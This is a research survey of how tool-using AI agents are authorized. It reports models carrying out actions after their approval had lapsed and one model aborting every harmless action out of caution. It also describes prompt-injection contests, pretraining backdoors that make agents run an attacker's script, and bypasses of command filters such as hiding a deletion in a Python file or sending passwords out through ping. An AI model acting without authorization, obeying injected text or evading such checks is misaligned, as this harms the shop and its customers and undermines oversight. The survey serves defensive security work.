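Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, measured how many invalid actions get through when each action must exactly match the approved one. A program took 10,302 approved agent actions and changed the circumstances of many of them before they took effect, which left 4,403 invalid. An executor that relied on the check made at approval let all 4,403 through. Requiring an exact match still let 60.5% of them through. Also checking the current state of the authorization stopped every invalid action and no valid ones. The 60.5% depends on the mix of changes the program made, so it isn't an estimate for real systems.

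### Five conditions at the moment of payment

Santos-Grueiro proposes *commit-time authorization*, which requires the executor to have a complete and current justification for the exact action at the moment it takes effect. A justification has five parts:

| Condition | For the refund | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | Someone approved this refund and nobody has withdrawn the approval | The approval service |
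| Current facts | The order is still as the employee saw it | The order database |
| Finished dependencies | The fraud check has finished | The fraud-check system |
| Exact binding | The card, amount and order are the approved ones | The executor, from the payment order |
| Permitted path | Nobody has cancelled the agent's run | The program that coordinates the agents |

Every policy has to require the grant and the binding. The shop decides which of the other conditions apply to refunds.

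In symbols, a justification is J = (g, P, O, b, e), for the grant, the facts, the dependencies, the binding and the path. If c is the exact action that the executor is about to carry out, then

Valid(J, c) = Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e).

The sign ∧ means "and". The last five terms are the conditions in the table. *Shape* means that no required part is missing, *Trusted* that each part comes from a service entitled to vouch for it, and *Coherent* that all the parts belong to the same justification. The executor may act if

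∃ J ∈ 𝒞 : Valid(J, c),

which means that at least one justification J, out of the set 𝒞 that came with the request, passes every test.

One valid approval is enough. If two managers separately approved the refund and one changes their mind, the other's approval still covers it. A system that rejected a payment whenever any approval had lapsed would block payments that somebody still authorizes.

The executor checks only the facts that the policy lists. If the shop didn't think to list bank reversals, a refund will still go through after one, because all five listed conditions are met. In a test suite written by other researchers, 25% of the attacks succeeded against Shu's design because the suite included conditions that the design didn't track.

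Listing too much can also void approvals that are still valid. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a simple check based on a counter that goes up whenever an agent's authority changes. If the system authorized a trading order at count 41, it refuses the order at count 42, even though nobody has edited a policy or withdrawn an approval. But if a whole service shares one counter, a change to somebody else's order also voids the refund's approval. In Santos-Grueiro's test, service-wide counters blocked all nine harmless cases, while checks limited to the facts behind each action blocked none.

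### Two bad approvals that look like one good one

The formula requires one justification that meets all the conditions. It's easy to program something weaker by mistake, namely that each condition is met by *some* justification. Santos-Grueiro shows the difference with a support ticket:

1. An approver accepts a change to the ticket, which is at version 7. This is approval 3.
2. Someone edits the ticket, and it becomes version 8.
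3. The approver accepts the change again, for version 8. This is approval 4.
4. The approver withdraws approval 4. Nobody remembers to withdraw approval 3.

| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 | Each condition checked separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the approval still in force? | Yes | No | Yes, from approval 3 |
| Is it for the current version? | No | Yes | Yes, from approval 4 |
| Result | Refuse | Refuse | Accept |

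The approver has withdrawn the only approval given for version 8 of the ticket. A program that checks each condition separately misses this, because it finds a different approval in force and a genuine, correct statement that the ticket is at version 8.

Santos-Grueiro proposes to fix this by having each service sign its statement together with an identifier for the justification it belongs to. The statement about version 8 names approval 4's justification, so the program can't combine it with approval 3. This depends on the services being honest and careful, since the mixture can pass if one of them reuses an identifier.

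The approval itself could also include the ticket version, so there would be no separate statement to mix in. That seems simpler when one service has all the relevant facts. If they are spread across several services, the approval service would have to confirm facts it can't check.

So far, such mixtures have appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, and none of the 17 product advisories involves one.

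### What the proofs establish

Santos-Grueiro proved the main properties of the design in an abstract model and checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. In the model, approvals can lapse, records can change and runs can end at any point between the executor's steps. Whenever these events occur, every action in the executor's log had a complete, valid justification when it took effect. If the policy requires a current version and the services issue honest statements with unique identifiers, each action also had an approval that someone gave for the current version.

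The proofs assume that no action bypasses the executor and that the executor checks and acts in one indivisible step. Of the 139 statements in the Lean files, 20 are counterexamples that show the limits of a check or an assumption. In one, an executor relies on an earlier check and carries out an action after the approver has withdrawn approval.

The proofs don't establish that the Python programs used in the tests behave like the model, or that the system recovers correctly from a crash. They also can't show whether the shop's policy lists the right facts.

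### Why the check and the payment must be one step

Suppose the executor checks with the approval service and finds that the refund is still approved. A tenth of a second later a manager withdraws the approval, and a tenth of a second after that the executor pays. Another check just before the payment would shorten the gap without closing it. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) makes the same point about version numbers, since another program can change a record between the comparison and the write.

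If the approval and the refund are in the same database, the executor can use a lock to prevent the approval from being withdrawn between the check and the refund. It locks the approval record, checks it, records the refund and releases the lock. If a manager withdraws the approval before the record is locked, the check fails and the executor refuses the refund. A manager who tries to withdraw it while the record is locked has to wait until the lock is released, which is too late to stop the refund.

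The lock has to cover everything the decision depends on, which may be more than the record that changes. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a team that has spent 9 credits of its daily limit of 10. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts. Both checks find 9 credits spent, so both transfers go through, and the team ends up spending 11. Locking the two accounts wouldn't help, because the transfers conflict only over the team's running total.

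One lock on the whole system would prevent this, but nobody could do anything else while a request waited for a person to decide. Peng and Wu suggest that the system instead either set the credit aside while the person decides or check the total again afterward. Checking again is probably better for a refund that waits over a weekend, because setting the credit aside would tie up part of the limit for two days.

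### Carrying an approval from one service to another

A lock doesn't work if approvals and payments are in different services' databases. The payment service can lock its own records, but it can't stop a manager from changing records in the approval service.

Santos-Grueiro handles this with a *reservation*. AID-Guard's reservations, described earlier, hold the single use that an approval allows. This kind also carries the approval to another service:

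1. A program called CommitGate finds a complete, valid justification for the refund.
2. The approval service checks it and issues a reservation. The reservation names the approval, the exact refund, the order's version, the policy's version, an expiry time and a one-time number.
3. The payment service checks the reservation, marks the one-time number as used and makes the payment, all in one indivisible step.

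The payment service no longer has to know whether the approval is still in force, only whether the reservation is. The price is that the reservation can outlive the approval. If a reservation is valid for a time τ, and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, then

time of payment − time of issue ≤ τ + 2ε.

The clock error counts twice because the approval service's clock may be fast, which sets the expiry time too late, while the payment service's clock is slow, which delays detection of the expiry. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a hundredth of a second, the information used for the payment is at most 1.02 seconds old.

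In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the approval service issues a reservation at tick 10 of a clock. The reservation expires at tick 12. The approver withdraws the approval at tick 11, but the payment service still accepts the reservation at tick 12 and refuses it only at tick 13. The action could therefore go ahead even though the withdrawal was genuine and in time. To prevent this, the approval service would need a way to cancel reservations, or both services would have to complete the action together.

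The guarantee is weaker for some of the five conditions than for others. The payment service checks the order's version again when it pays, so a last-moment change to the order still blocks the refund. Dependencies and the permitted path are checked only when the approval service issues the reservation, so if someone cancels the agent's run half a second later, the shop still pays the refund.

It therefore matters when the shop requests the reservation. If it does so on Friday, the reservation has to last until Monday, and the manager's withdrawal on Saturday has no effect. If it does so on Monday, just before the payment, the approval service already has a record of the withdrawal and rejects the request. Only a withdrawal in the last second or so can be missed, which seems acceptable for $50. However, a reservation that is too short may expire before the payment service processes it.

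An outside payment company probably won't accept the shop's reservations. The shop's own executor would then have to use up the reservation before sending the payment order. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that revoking the agent's credential doesn't cancel a request that has already gone out. The shop would have to ask the payment company to stop the refund.

### Withdrawals that don't reach the executor

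All of this assumes that the executor, or the approval service on its behalf, looks up the current state of the approval. Many systems instead keep copies of permissions near where they use them, and send a message when someone withdraws a permission.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when a withdrawal of approval is received but not passed on. They sent a withdrawal to two receivers, each of which had to pass it on to four gateways. Both receivers confirmed and stored the message. The researchers then blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. Those four gateways still carried out all 112 calls they received, out of 225 in total. The share is about half because the researchers divided the calls that way, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But the test does show that a receiver's confirmation is poor evidence that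 a withdrawal has taken effect.

Cancelling an agent may not stop its pending action. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) reports tests in which worker agents confirmed that they had received a cancellation, but the system still accepted their pending action. The system refused it only when the executor itself had a barrier. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) reports related gaps in widely used agent frameworks, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In all five frameworks that pause for approval before an action, the pause stopped only one branch of the agent's work. An action in a parallel branch could take effect before the person had decided, so a rejection came too late to prevent it.

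### Do models notice the change?

A capable model might notice that an approval has lapsed and stop. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that involved making a lasting change in a service. Each model was instructed to make the change only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still held.

Partway through each task, the test withdrew the approval or changed something the approval depended on. In the *silent* version, the model got no signal. In the *notice* version, a factual message about the change came with the result of the model's previous step. In the *status* version, the model could use a tool to check the current state. Each version had 36 runs per model, two for each task, with no check at the executor. The table counts the runs in which the model completed the task by doing something it was no longer authorized to do.

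| Model | Silent | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

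Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's API refused 107 of its 288 runs across the whole study, under a cybersecurity category that also catches harmless security work. The refusals had little to do with the lapsed approvals, since they affected 36% of the runs in which nothing changed and 38% of the others, and most came before the change. But the API refused all runs of three tasks and none of six others, so Fable's figures cover a different selection of tasks and aren't directly comparable with the rest.

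In 22 of the 36 silent runs, the approval or the permitted path had changed and none of the model's ordinary tools could have revealed it, so the silent results make the models look worse than they should. In the other 14, reading the record again would have revealed the change. GPT still went ahead in 8 of those 14, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13, and Fable did so in 6 of the 11 that its provider answered.

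A timely notice greatly reduced unauthorized completions. Santos-Grueiro also compared pairs of runs that were identical up to the change, and unauthorized completions fell for all five models when there was a notice. Qwen still went ahead in 15 runs with a notice. In 12 of them, it had sent the final request together with the preparatory one, so the notice came too late to stop it.

The status tool helped GPT, which nearly always used it, but helped the other models much less. Newer models may check more often, but even a careful model will miss a withdrawal if a manager makes it after the model's last check.

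Another of Santos-Grueiro's tests suggests that warnings can also make models too cautious. Each model received a record, with a flag if it was no longer valid, and could only commit the action or abort. Qwen committed 207 of 215 flagged actions. GPT committed only 4, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones, because it would have checked again first and the test didn't allow that.

An ordinary success score won't reveal that an approval is no longer valid. Santos-Grueiro added a permission that could be withdrawn to three customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, τ-bench. When the permission lapsed just before the change, Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet still made the change in all 12 of their runs. The benchmark's official scorer gave every run full marks because it compares only the final database with the expected one.

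The study used artificial tasks and ran each combination once, so the exact counts shouldn't carry much weight. It does show that a shop can't rely on the model to notice a withdrawn approval unless the model is notified in time, and that stating the rule in the prompt is no substitute for that notice.

### When the world changes between looking and acting

There is still little research on this kind of gap in agents, and what exists is recent. Of 39 papers on the security of what agents execute, Rashidi found only two that covered it.

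Lilienthal and Hong (2025) presented *Mind the Gap* as the first study of the problem. They took 66 tasks, such as handling email, bank payments and travel bookings, from an existing benchmark and looked for cases in which the agent reads something and later acts as if it were still true. They judged that 56 of the tasks contained such a gap. A badly timed change could have caused an error in those tasks, but the count doesn't show that any error occurred.

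One study tested three defences with GPT-4o, now an old model, against plans that leave a gap between a check and the action that relies on it. Rewriting the user's request to discourage such plans reduced their number from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor detected at most 25% of the gaps, since it used only the tool descriptions and not what the user wanted. The third defence merged two tool calls into one, so that the model no longer ran between them. Combining all three defences reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable sequence from 12% to 8%, or from about eight runs to five, and the average gap from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

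The merged tools were clearly the most useful part. They come close to the indivisible step that Santos-Grueiro requires, but they fall short of it because another program can still change a record within 0.08 seconds, unless the service that holds the record locks it.

The gap is longer for agents that operate a web browser or a desktop, because they take a screenshot and process it before clicking. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured an average of 6.5 seconds between screenshot and click over ten tasks, with a range of 3 to 13 seconds.

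*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial web pages and five real sites that changed during this interval. On one page, the agents were supposed to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600. The price was $500 when they looked and $700 when they clicked, and all ten bought the ticket. Seven agents failed in all 14 cases. The other three still clicked the right button when a pop-up or an advert moved into its place, because they selected the button by its identity in the page's code and not by its position on the screen. That didn't help with the ticket, where only the price had changed.

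Jiang and colleagues then tried to protect one of the agents. Adding a warning about page updates to its instructions made no measurable difference. A small program that watched the page and cancelled the click if anything relevant had changed prevented failure in all 14 cases. It left a gap of about 0.13 seconds, and on busy pages it may also cancel clicks because of harmless changes such as a new advert.

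Such a program works only if it registers the change. In a small test in *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents on different devices, the browser rejected clicks based on a page version older than the latest one recorded. When the page changed but no new version was recorded, the click went through.

Browsers have no way to check a page and click on it in one indivisible step. Jiang and colleagues suggest letting an agent send a click with a condition, so that the browser would click only if the condition still held. A ticket seller could do something similar on its own server by accepting a maximum price with each order and refusing to sell above it. A dishonest seller wouldn't enforce that maximum, so the buyer would still need a payment approval with a $600 limit that the seller can't change.

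## What changes when the model itself may be subverted?

An executor that compares each payment with its approval protects the approved request from being changed, even if the request was bad. If the model proposed a $480 refund to the wrong account and the employee accepted it, the digests match and the executor pays the wrong account.

A model is *subverted* when its outputs serve an aim other than that of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. The table compares two kinds of subversion with the simpler case in which the model is honest but someone alters its output.

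| Case | How the wrong refund arises | What the employee approves |
|---|---|---|
| Altered output | The model writes $50, and a relay or the runtime later changes it to $480 | $50 |
| Injected text | The customer's message contains hidden instructions, and the model follows them | $480 |
| Subverted weights, serving or training | The model writes $480 although nobody in the conversation told it to | $480 |

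Binding catches the altered output because the payment order differs from the approval. With a subverted model, the two are the same.

When an attack comes through injected text, the model is sound until it reads that text, so the shop can base a defence on anything the model produced earlier. If someone has tampered with the weights, the shop has no earlier output it can trust.

### Does injected text still work?

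*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to steer 13 leading models with planted text. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even the lowest rate is a problem for a shop that accepts messages from anyone. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 messages would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

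Newer models resist these attacks much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from the contest succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. The Google DeepMind researchers then built a stronger attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and get up to 320 attempts per scenario. In one of the 100 scenarios, a user books a tutoring session, and the attack succeeds if the model also enters certain blood pressure readings in a health tracker.

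Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models tested, held out for the first 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and for all 320 in 66. The other six held out in 1 to 10 scenarios. Argon was also the attacker in these tests. When weaker Gemini models attacked it, Argon held out for 150 attempts in every scenario or nearly every one.

The attackers' goals were harmless by design, so a model that failed this test might still refuse a plainly criminal request. The researchers also switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models. But a refund is as ordinary for a refund agent as a health-tracker entry, so a test with harmless goals is fairly close to the shop's situation.

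### Can someone plant the behaviour in the model itself?

A *backdoor* makes a model behave normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. Researchers have studied backdoors since at least 2017, and by 2023 they had planted them in language models during the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions. Early studies of pretraining, the first and largest stage, assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, which for a large model would be a huge amount of text.

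Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the poisoned share of the training text hardly matters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The backdoor only made the models write gibberish, and in a related experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

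A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that made agents download a script from the attacker's server and run it. They trained three small models from scratch, with 0.1% of the text poisoned, and then turned them into command-line agents using only clean data. One version of the trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which would be common on that company's own computers.

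With that trigger, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller models. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued it and did as well on ordinary tasks as models without a backdoor, so a company that tested one before buying it would have seen nothing wrong.

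The poison came to about 100 million tokens, which is a lot for an outsider to get into a training set, though some attacks still worked with about 500,000. Commercial models are also far larger and go through much more training afterwards. The attacks were more successful on the larger of these three models, but that is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

There are other routes into a model:

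- *Fine-tuning.* Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, planted backdoors through poisoned records of agents' work, through base models that already had a backdoor, and through the environments in which agents practise.
- *Editing the weights.* In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026), an ordinary language model received another model's weights and a written instruction, and inserted the backdoor directly. This sometimes took remarkably few changes.
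- *Serving.* *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) considers an attacker who changes individual bits of a model in memory while it is running, for example from another customer's virtual machine on the same cloud server. A check of the model's file before loading would not detect this.

A model may also work against its principal even if no one has planted anything in it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) cites recent incidents in which agents exceeded their authority without an outside attacker directing them.

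### A valid approval for the wrong refund

Suppose a subverted model handles the broken lamp. It proposes a refund of $480 to a card the shop has not seen before, and explains that the customer also returned a chair and has changed banks. The employee has forty other refunds waiting and approves this one.

Every later check then succeeds, because $480 is within the policy limit and the payment order matches a current, unused approval.

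The executor can't repair an unsound approval, but a design can reduce how much of the approval depends on the model and limit the damage from a bad proposal.

### The model's word is not evidence

Tool calls often have fields for a reason, a risk level or the name of an approver. These are convenient when the model can be trusted, but if it is subverted, the attacker is in effect filling them in. The policy engine should get the approval from the approval service and the purpose from the employee's own request. It should look up the risk in a fixed table of tools and amounts, so that a $480 refund gets the same risk level even if the model labels it "routine correction".

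*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes no assumptions about the model's behaviour. Its security argument has to hold even if the model contains a backdoor. The paper also treats the model as a possible attacker of the checks themselves, so a policy engine has to cope with deliberately malformed requests, much as an operating system has to cope with a hostile program.

A second model that judges the first one's requests gives limited protection. Nobody can specify exactly which requests the judge will accept, and an attacker can look for text that fools both models. If both come from the same supplier, they may also share a backdoor. The same caution applies to summaries that a model writes for the human approver.

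### Facts from the systems that own them

If we can't rely on the model to confirm the lamp's price, something else has to confirm it. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) takes its answer from professions such as medicine. Before a patient gets a controlled drug, separate bodies confirm the patient's record, the doctor's licence and the absence of dangerous interactions, without having to judge the doctor's reasoning.

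Salfeld-Nebgen's *courier pattern* gives an agent the job of carrying evidence that it can't forge:

1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. A trusted hub replies with a random identifier and a list of the facts the agent must prove.
2. The agent asks the service responsible for each fact. That service checks the fact and signs a statement with the result, the identifier and an expiry time.
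3. The agent brings the statements to the hub, which verifies the signatures, identifiers and expiry times and makes sure that nothing is missing.
4. The hub applies a fixed rule to the facts. If they satisfy it, the hub carries out the action or issues a narrow permission for it.

In the lamp example, the order database would show that the customer paid $50 and which card they used, so the $480 proposal would fail however convincing the model's story about the chair was.

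Each statement also has to name the thing it describes. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example of a software release, the testing service signs a statement that the tests passed, but the statement doesn't include the version tested. If the agent chooses which version the service looks up, a subverted agent could ask about a good version and release a bad one. A statement about the lamp should therefore include the order number as well as the price.

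A compromised order database could still confirm $480. Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges that an agent can request a fully documented action for the wrong reason, such as a refund the customer never asked for.

### Permissions fixed before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, takes advantage of the fact that injected text can't affect a model that has not read it yet. It splits the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, a proposed extension, describe how it works:

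1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a plan in the form of a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a *quarantined* model that has no tools. This model returns a value, such as a name or an amount.
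4. The interpreter tags the value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tags against the shop's policy.

Suppose the employee asks the agent to refund the amount in the customer's message. Hidden instructions in the message can't add a second payment, because the plan already exists, but they can still make the quarantined model return 480 instead of 50. The 480 is tagged as coming from the customer, though, and the policy can refuse to pay any amount with that tag.

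*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) works through a similar case with an email. An injected instruction couldn't change the subject or the body, but the recipient's address came from an untrusted email and stayed marked as untrusted. Whether the message should go out then depends on the policy.

Another way to define the goal is to judge the agent by how its behaviour differs from an ideal agent's. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the ideal agent has the same plan and monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text. This comparison separates harm caused by the injection from harm already in the plan.

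FIDES, a Microsoft design by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, is less rigid. It labels all data as trusted or untrusted, and a value that depends on two others gets the less trusted label:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), where trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted.

Here, ℓ is the label and z is the value computed from x and y. The same rule applies to the planning model's conversation. FIDES keeps untrusted tool results in variables that the model can pass on without reading. The model may read a variable, but doing so makes the conversation untrusted, and the policy then blocks tool calls that require a trusted conversation.

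*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a person *endorse* such content instead. If a harmless email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. The person has to be sure that the email is harmless, because the agent will treat everything in it as trusted.

Committing to a plan early rules out some useful work. Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Pincer*, point out that a user may want an agent to do whatever task is in the latest email, which a plan written beforehand can't include. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

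These designs trust the planning model, which is a more serious limit when that model may be subverted. Costa and colleagues count the language model among the trusted parts, as do Kolluri and colleagues. A planner with a backdoor can write a malicious plan in response to a harmless request. In the attack by Hu and colleagues, the trigger can be a file path in the user's own request, so CaMeL's privileged model would read it even without reading untrusted text. Separating the two models would not block the resulting plan, though a policy on tool calls might.

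Zhu and Wang don't trust the planner. In their design, a gateway turns the user's message into an *intent certificate*, a short-lived list of the actions the request justifies, the records they may apply to and their limits. Attachments, web pages, tool results, stored memories and the model's own earlier answers can't add anything to it. If an employee asks for a summary of an attachment that contains an instruction to export all customer records, the certificate covers only the summary, so the gateway hides the export tool and refuses any call to it.

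The certificate can take permissions away but never add them:

P_session(u) ⪯ P_static(a).

Request u can't have more permissions than the agent's software a already has, even if the certificate is wrong. But a wrong certificate may fail to narrow those permissions, and the refund agent could then pay any amount the shop's standing policy allows. Zhu and Wang let either rules or a model write the certificate. For payments, rules seem safer, since a model that writes certificates could itself be subverted.

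Some requests need more than one certificate. If a user asks the agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user picks, the first certificate allows the agent only to search for records and display them. The gateway issues a second certificate for the deletion after the user has chosen a record.

### Card numbers the model never reads

Checks on payments don't stop a subverted model from leaking bank details that it has read.

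In SecureClaw, the design with the preview and commit steps, the gateway therefore keeps sensitive data away from the runtime and the model. In Ma and Schmid's example, an agent forwards an invoice. The gateway stores the invoice and returns a *reference ID*, such as INV_42, with a short summary (vendor A, $4,200, due Friday). The agent can put INV_42 in an email request, but only the executor can replace it with the real invoice, and only after checking the approval.

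The ID is an unpredictable label that contains no data from the invoice. The gateway records who may use it, in which session, for which destinations and until when. An agent that copied INV_42 into a message to a stranger would reveal only the label.

The summary is the weak point because the model needs some information to plan with. Fixed rules generate the summary without a language model. They keep at most eight fields or items per group, shorten long text to 512 characters, and replace email addresses and account numbers with temporary codes. A subverted model can still leak whatever remains.

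A subverted model can also choose the wrong ID. If CARD_7 belongs to the customer and CARD_8 to an accomplice, hiding both card numbers doesn't stop the model from requesting a refund to CARD_8. The order database still has to confirm which card paid for the lamp.

### Ten refunds of $480

A model allowed to make payments of up to $500 without approval can pay $480 ten times. Each payment follows the rule, but together they cost the shop $4,800.

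Different actions can also combine to cause harm. Kurakin and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work: listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine tasks, but in sequence they amount to a ransomware attack. Salfeld-Nebgen's courier pattern doesn't prevent this either, because an agent can split a harmful goal into steps that each have proper evidence. In their review, Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the two main unsolved gaps in agent authorization.

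A running total is the easiest such limit to add. If the shop has already paid out S today, the executor could allow a new refund of a dollars only if

a ≤ 500 and S + a ≤ 1,000.

With these invented limits, the model gets two refunds of $480 through and the third fails. The executor must keep the total itself, because a subverted model could reset a per-session count by starting a new session. The executor must also update the total in the same indivisible step as the payment.

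Totals don't help with sequences such as the ransomware example, where the order matters. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before the first tool call. It converts the plan into a diagram of possible states and uses a *model checker*, a program that examines every path through such a diagram. One of its rules for payments is

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "at every step of every path". The rule requires that neither the recipient nor the amount of any payment depends on untrusted data. Other rules can require approval before a certain step or require the agent to close every ticket it opens. If a plan breaks a rule, the checker returns an example of the violation, and the planning model can try to repair the plan.

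CaMeLoT treats loops as if they could repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans. Because it examines one plan at a time, it can't detect a model that spreads its steps over several requests, each with a plan that is harmless on its own. Detecting this again requires a record outside the model.

### Code that does something else when it runs

Agents often write programs and run them. The shop could show an employee a script, compute its digest and make sure that exactly this script runs. But the digest identifies only the script's text, and what the script does also depends on the files it reads, the libraries it loads and the replies it gets over the network. A script that fetches its next instructions from a website can do something different on every run while its text and digest stay the same.

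Filters on tool calls have the same difficulty. Rathee and colleagues describe a case in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier decides whether to allow each command. The classifier blocked a command that deletes files but allowed a harmlessly named Python file containing the same command. They consider it impractical for any such filter to work out what code will do, especially if the dangerous part is deep inside a library.

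Even a familiar command can have an unexpected use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data out, but let "ping", a simple network test, run without it. An injected instruction could use ping to send out passwords by including them in the name of the computer to contact.

The safer approach is to confine the code while it runs. A script that sorts refund requests needs to read one file and write another. If the operating system blocks everything else, including the network and the payment key, a hidden instruction can do little. The confinement must also cover indirect routes, because a permitted service might forward requests to places the script can't reach directly.

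Confinement won't make the script's output correct. A malicious script can still change $50 to $480 in the file it is allowed to write, so the executor has to compare the amount with the order.

### When the only explanation comes from the agent

An agent in a sandbox sometimes needs a file it has no permission to open. Asking the user every time leads to careless approvals, so Pincer has a second language model, called the *digital twin*, decide on the user's behalf. The twin learns from the user's past requests and permissions.

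The request comes from an agent that an attacker may control. If the twin used only trusted information, such as what the user has typed, it could not identify which file the agent had requested, and its decision would be little better than chance. But the file's name and the agent's stated reason for requesting it could both be deceptive.

In an example from Rathee and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarize some tax documents. An attacker has added a file called "taxreturn2025-corrected.txt" to a software project that the user shares. The agent mistakes the file for a misplaced tax return and asks to read it. The file's name could mislead the twin in the same way.

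Pincer therefore hides the file's persuasive name from the twin by replacing each part of the path with a random-looking code, using a secret key that the twin doesn't have. The path "taxes/w2.txt" might become "a3321a/ddd9dd". The same folder always gets the same code, so the twin can still detect that earlier tax work used files in folder a3321a and that the new file is somewhere else.

The twin then votes three times, and all three votes must be in favour:

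| Vote | What the twin considers |
|---|---|
| 1 | The user's own words and permissions, past file use and the requested file, with all names coded |
| 2 | The same, plus the file's contents, the agent's reason and its earlier requests |
| 3 | The same as vote 1, plus a list of permissions that the twin drew up when the task began |

The agent's explanation affects only the second vote. It can lead to the agent being denied a permission, but it can't overturn a refusal from the first vote. The third vote guards against a task that grows step by step as the agent reads more.

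Rathee and colleagues prove that Pincer never grants a request that the first vote would reject. This follows from requiring all three votes, but doesn't show that the first vote is right. Coding the names also removes useful clues, so the twin can't tell a real tax return in an unusual folder from a planted one. If the twin repeatedly refuses something that the agent needs, it can ask the user.

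The design also assumes that nobody has tampered with its models' weights. It is meant for cases where an agent has read something malicious. If the agent and the twin ran on the same backdoored model, their agreement would mean very little.

### Should the model or the system around it provide the security?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for relying on the system around the model for security. It notes that researchers spent years trying to make image-recognition models resist manipulated pictures, but attackers kept getting past the defences, and that the same has happened with language models. People can inspect the reasons for a fixed policy's decisions, and tightening the policy never reopens something it already blocked. Retraining a model does not guarantee that what it blocked before will stay blocked.

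The first argument for working on the model is that rules can't express some instructions. A user may tell an agent not to share anything sensitive, but no formal policy language defines "sensitive" for every document and recipient. Strict designs can also make agents less useful, and Rathee and colleagues argue that some sacrifice too much usefulness for anyone to adopt them.

Training has also brought progress. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI researchers trained an automated attacker against models that were learning to resist it, then used it to make GPT-5.6 highly robust to prompt injection. They hope that each generation of attackers will help protect the next generation of models. This approach addresses one worry raised by the Google DeepMind results, where a stronger attacker broke defences that had held against weaker ones. However, it works only as long as the developers' attacker is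 at least as good as everyone else's.

Supporters of system-level security reply that a robust model is welcome but shouldn't be what authorizes an action, because it can behave differently from one run to the next and an attacker can keep trying. They admit that turning a person's wishes into a correct formal policy is unsolved. Critics also object that a sufficiently capable model will find a way out of any system built to contain it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* answers that the recent failures came from incomplete containment and don't show that containment can't work. That answer is only partly reassuring, because it means the builders must find every gap before the model does.

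The two sides agree more than this suggests. Kurakin and colleagues, who study attacks on models, conclude that hardening the model is probably not enough on its own, and the systems researchers want models to do the planning and interpretation. They mainly disagree about which part of the system should make the final decision on an action.

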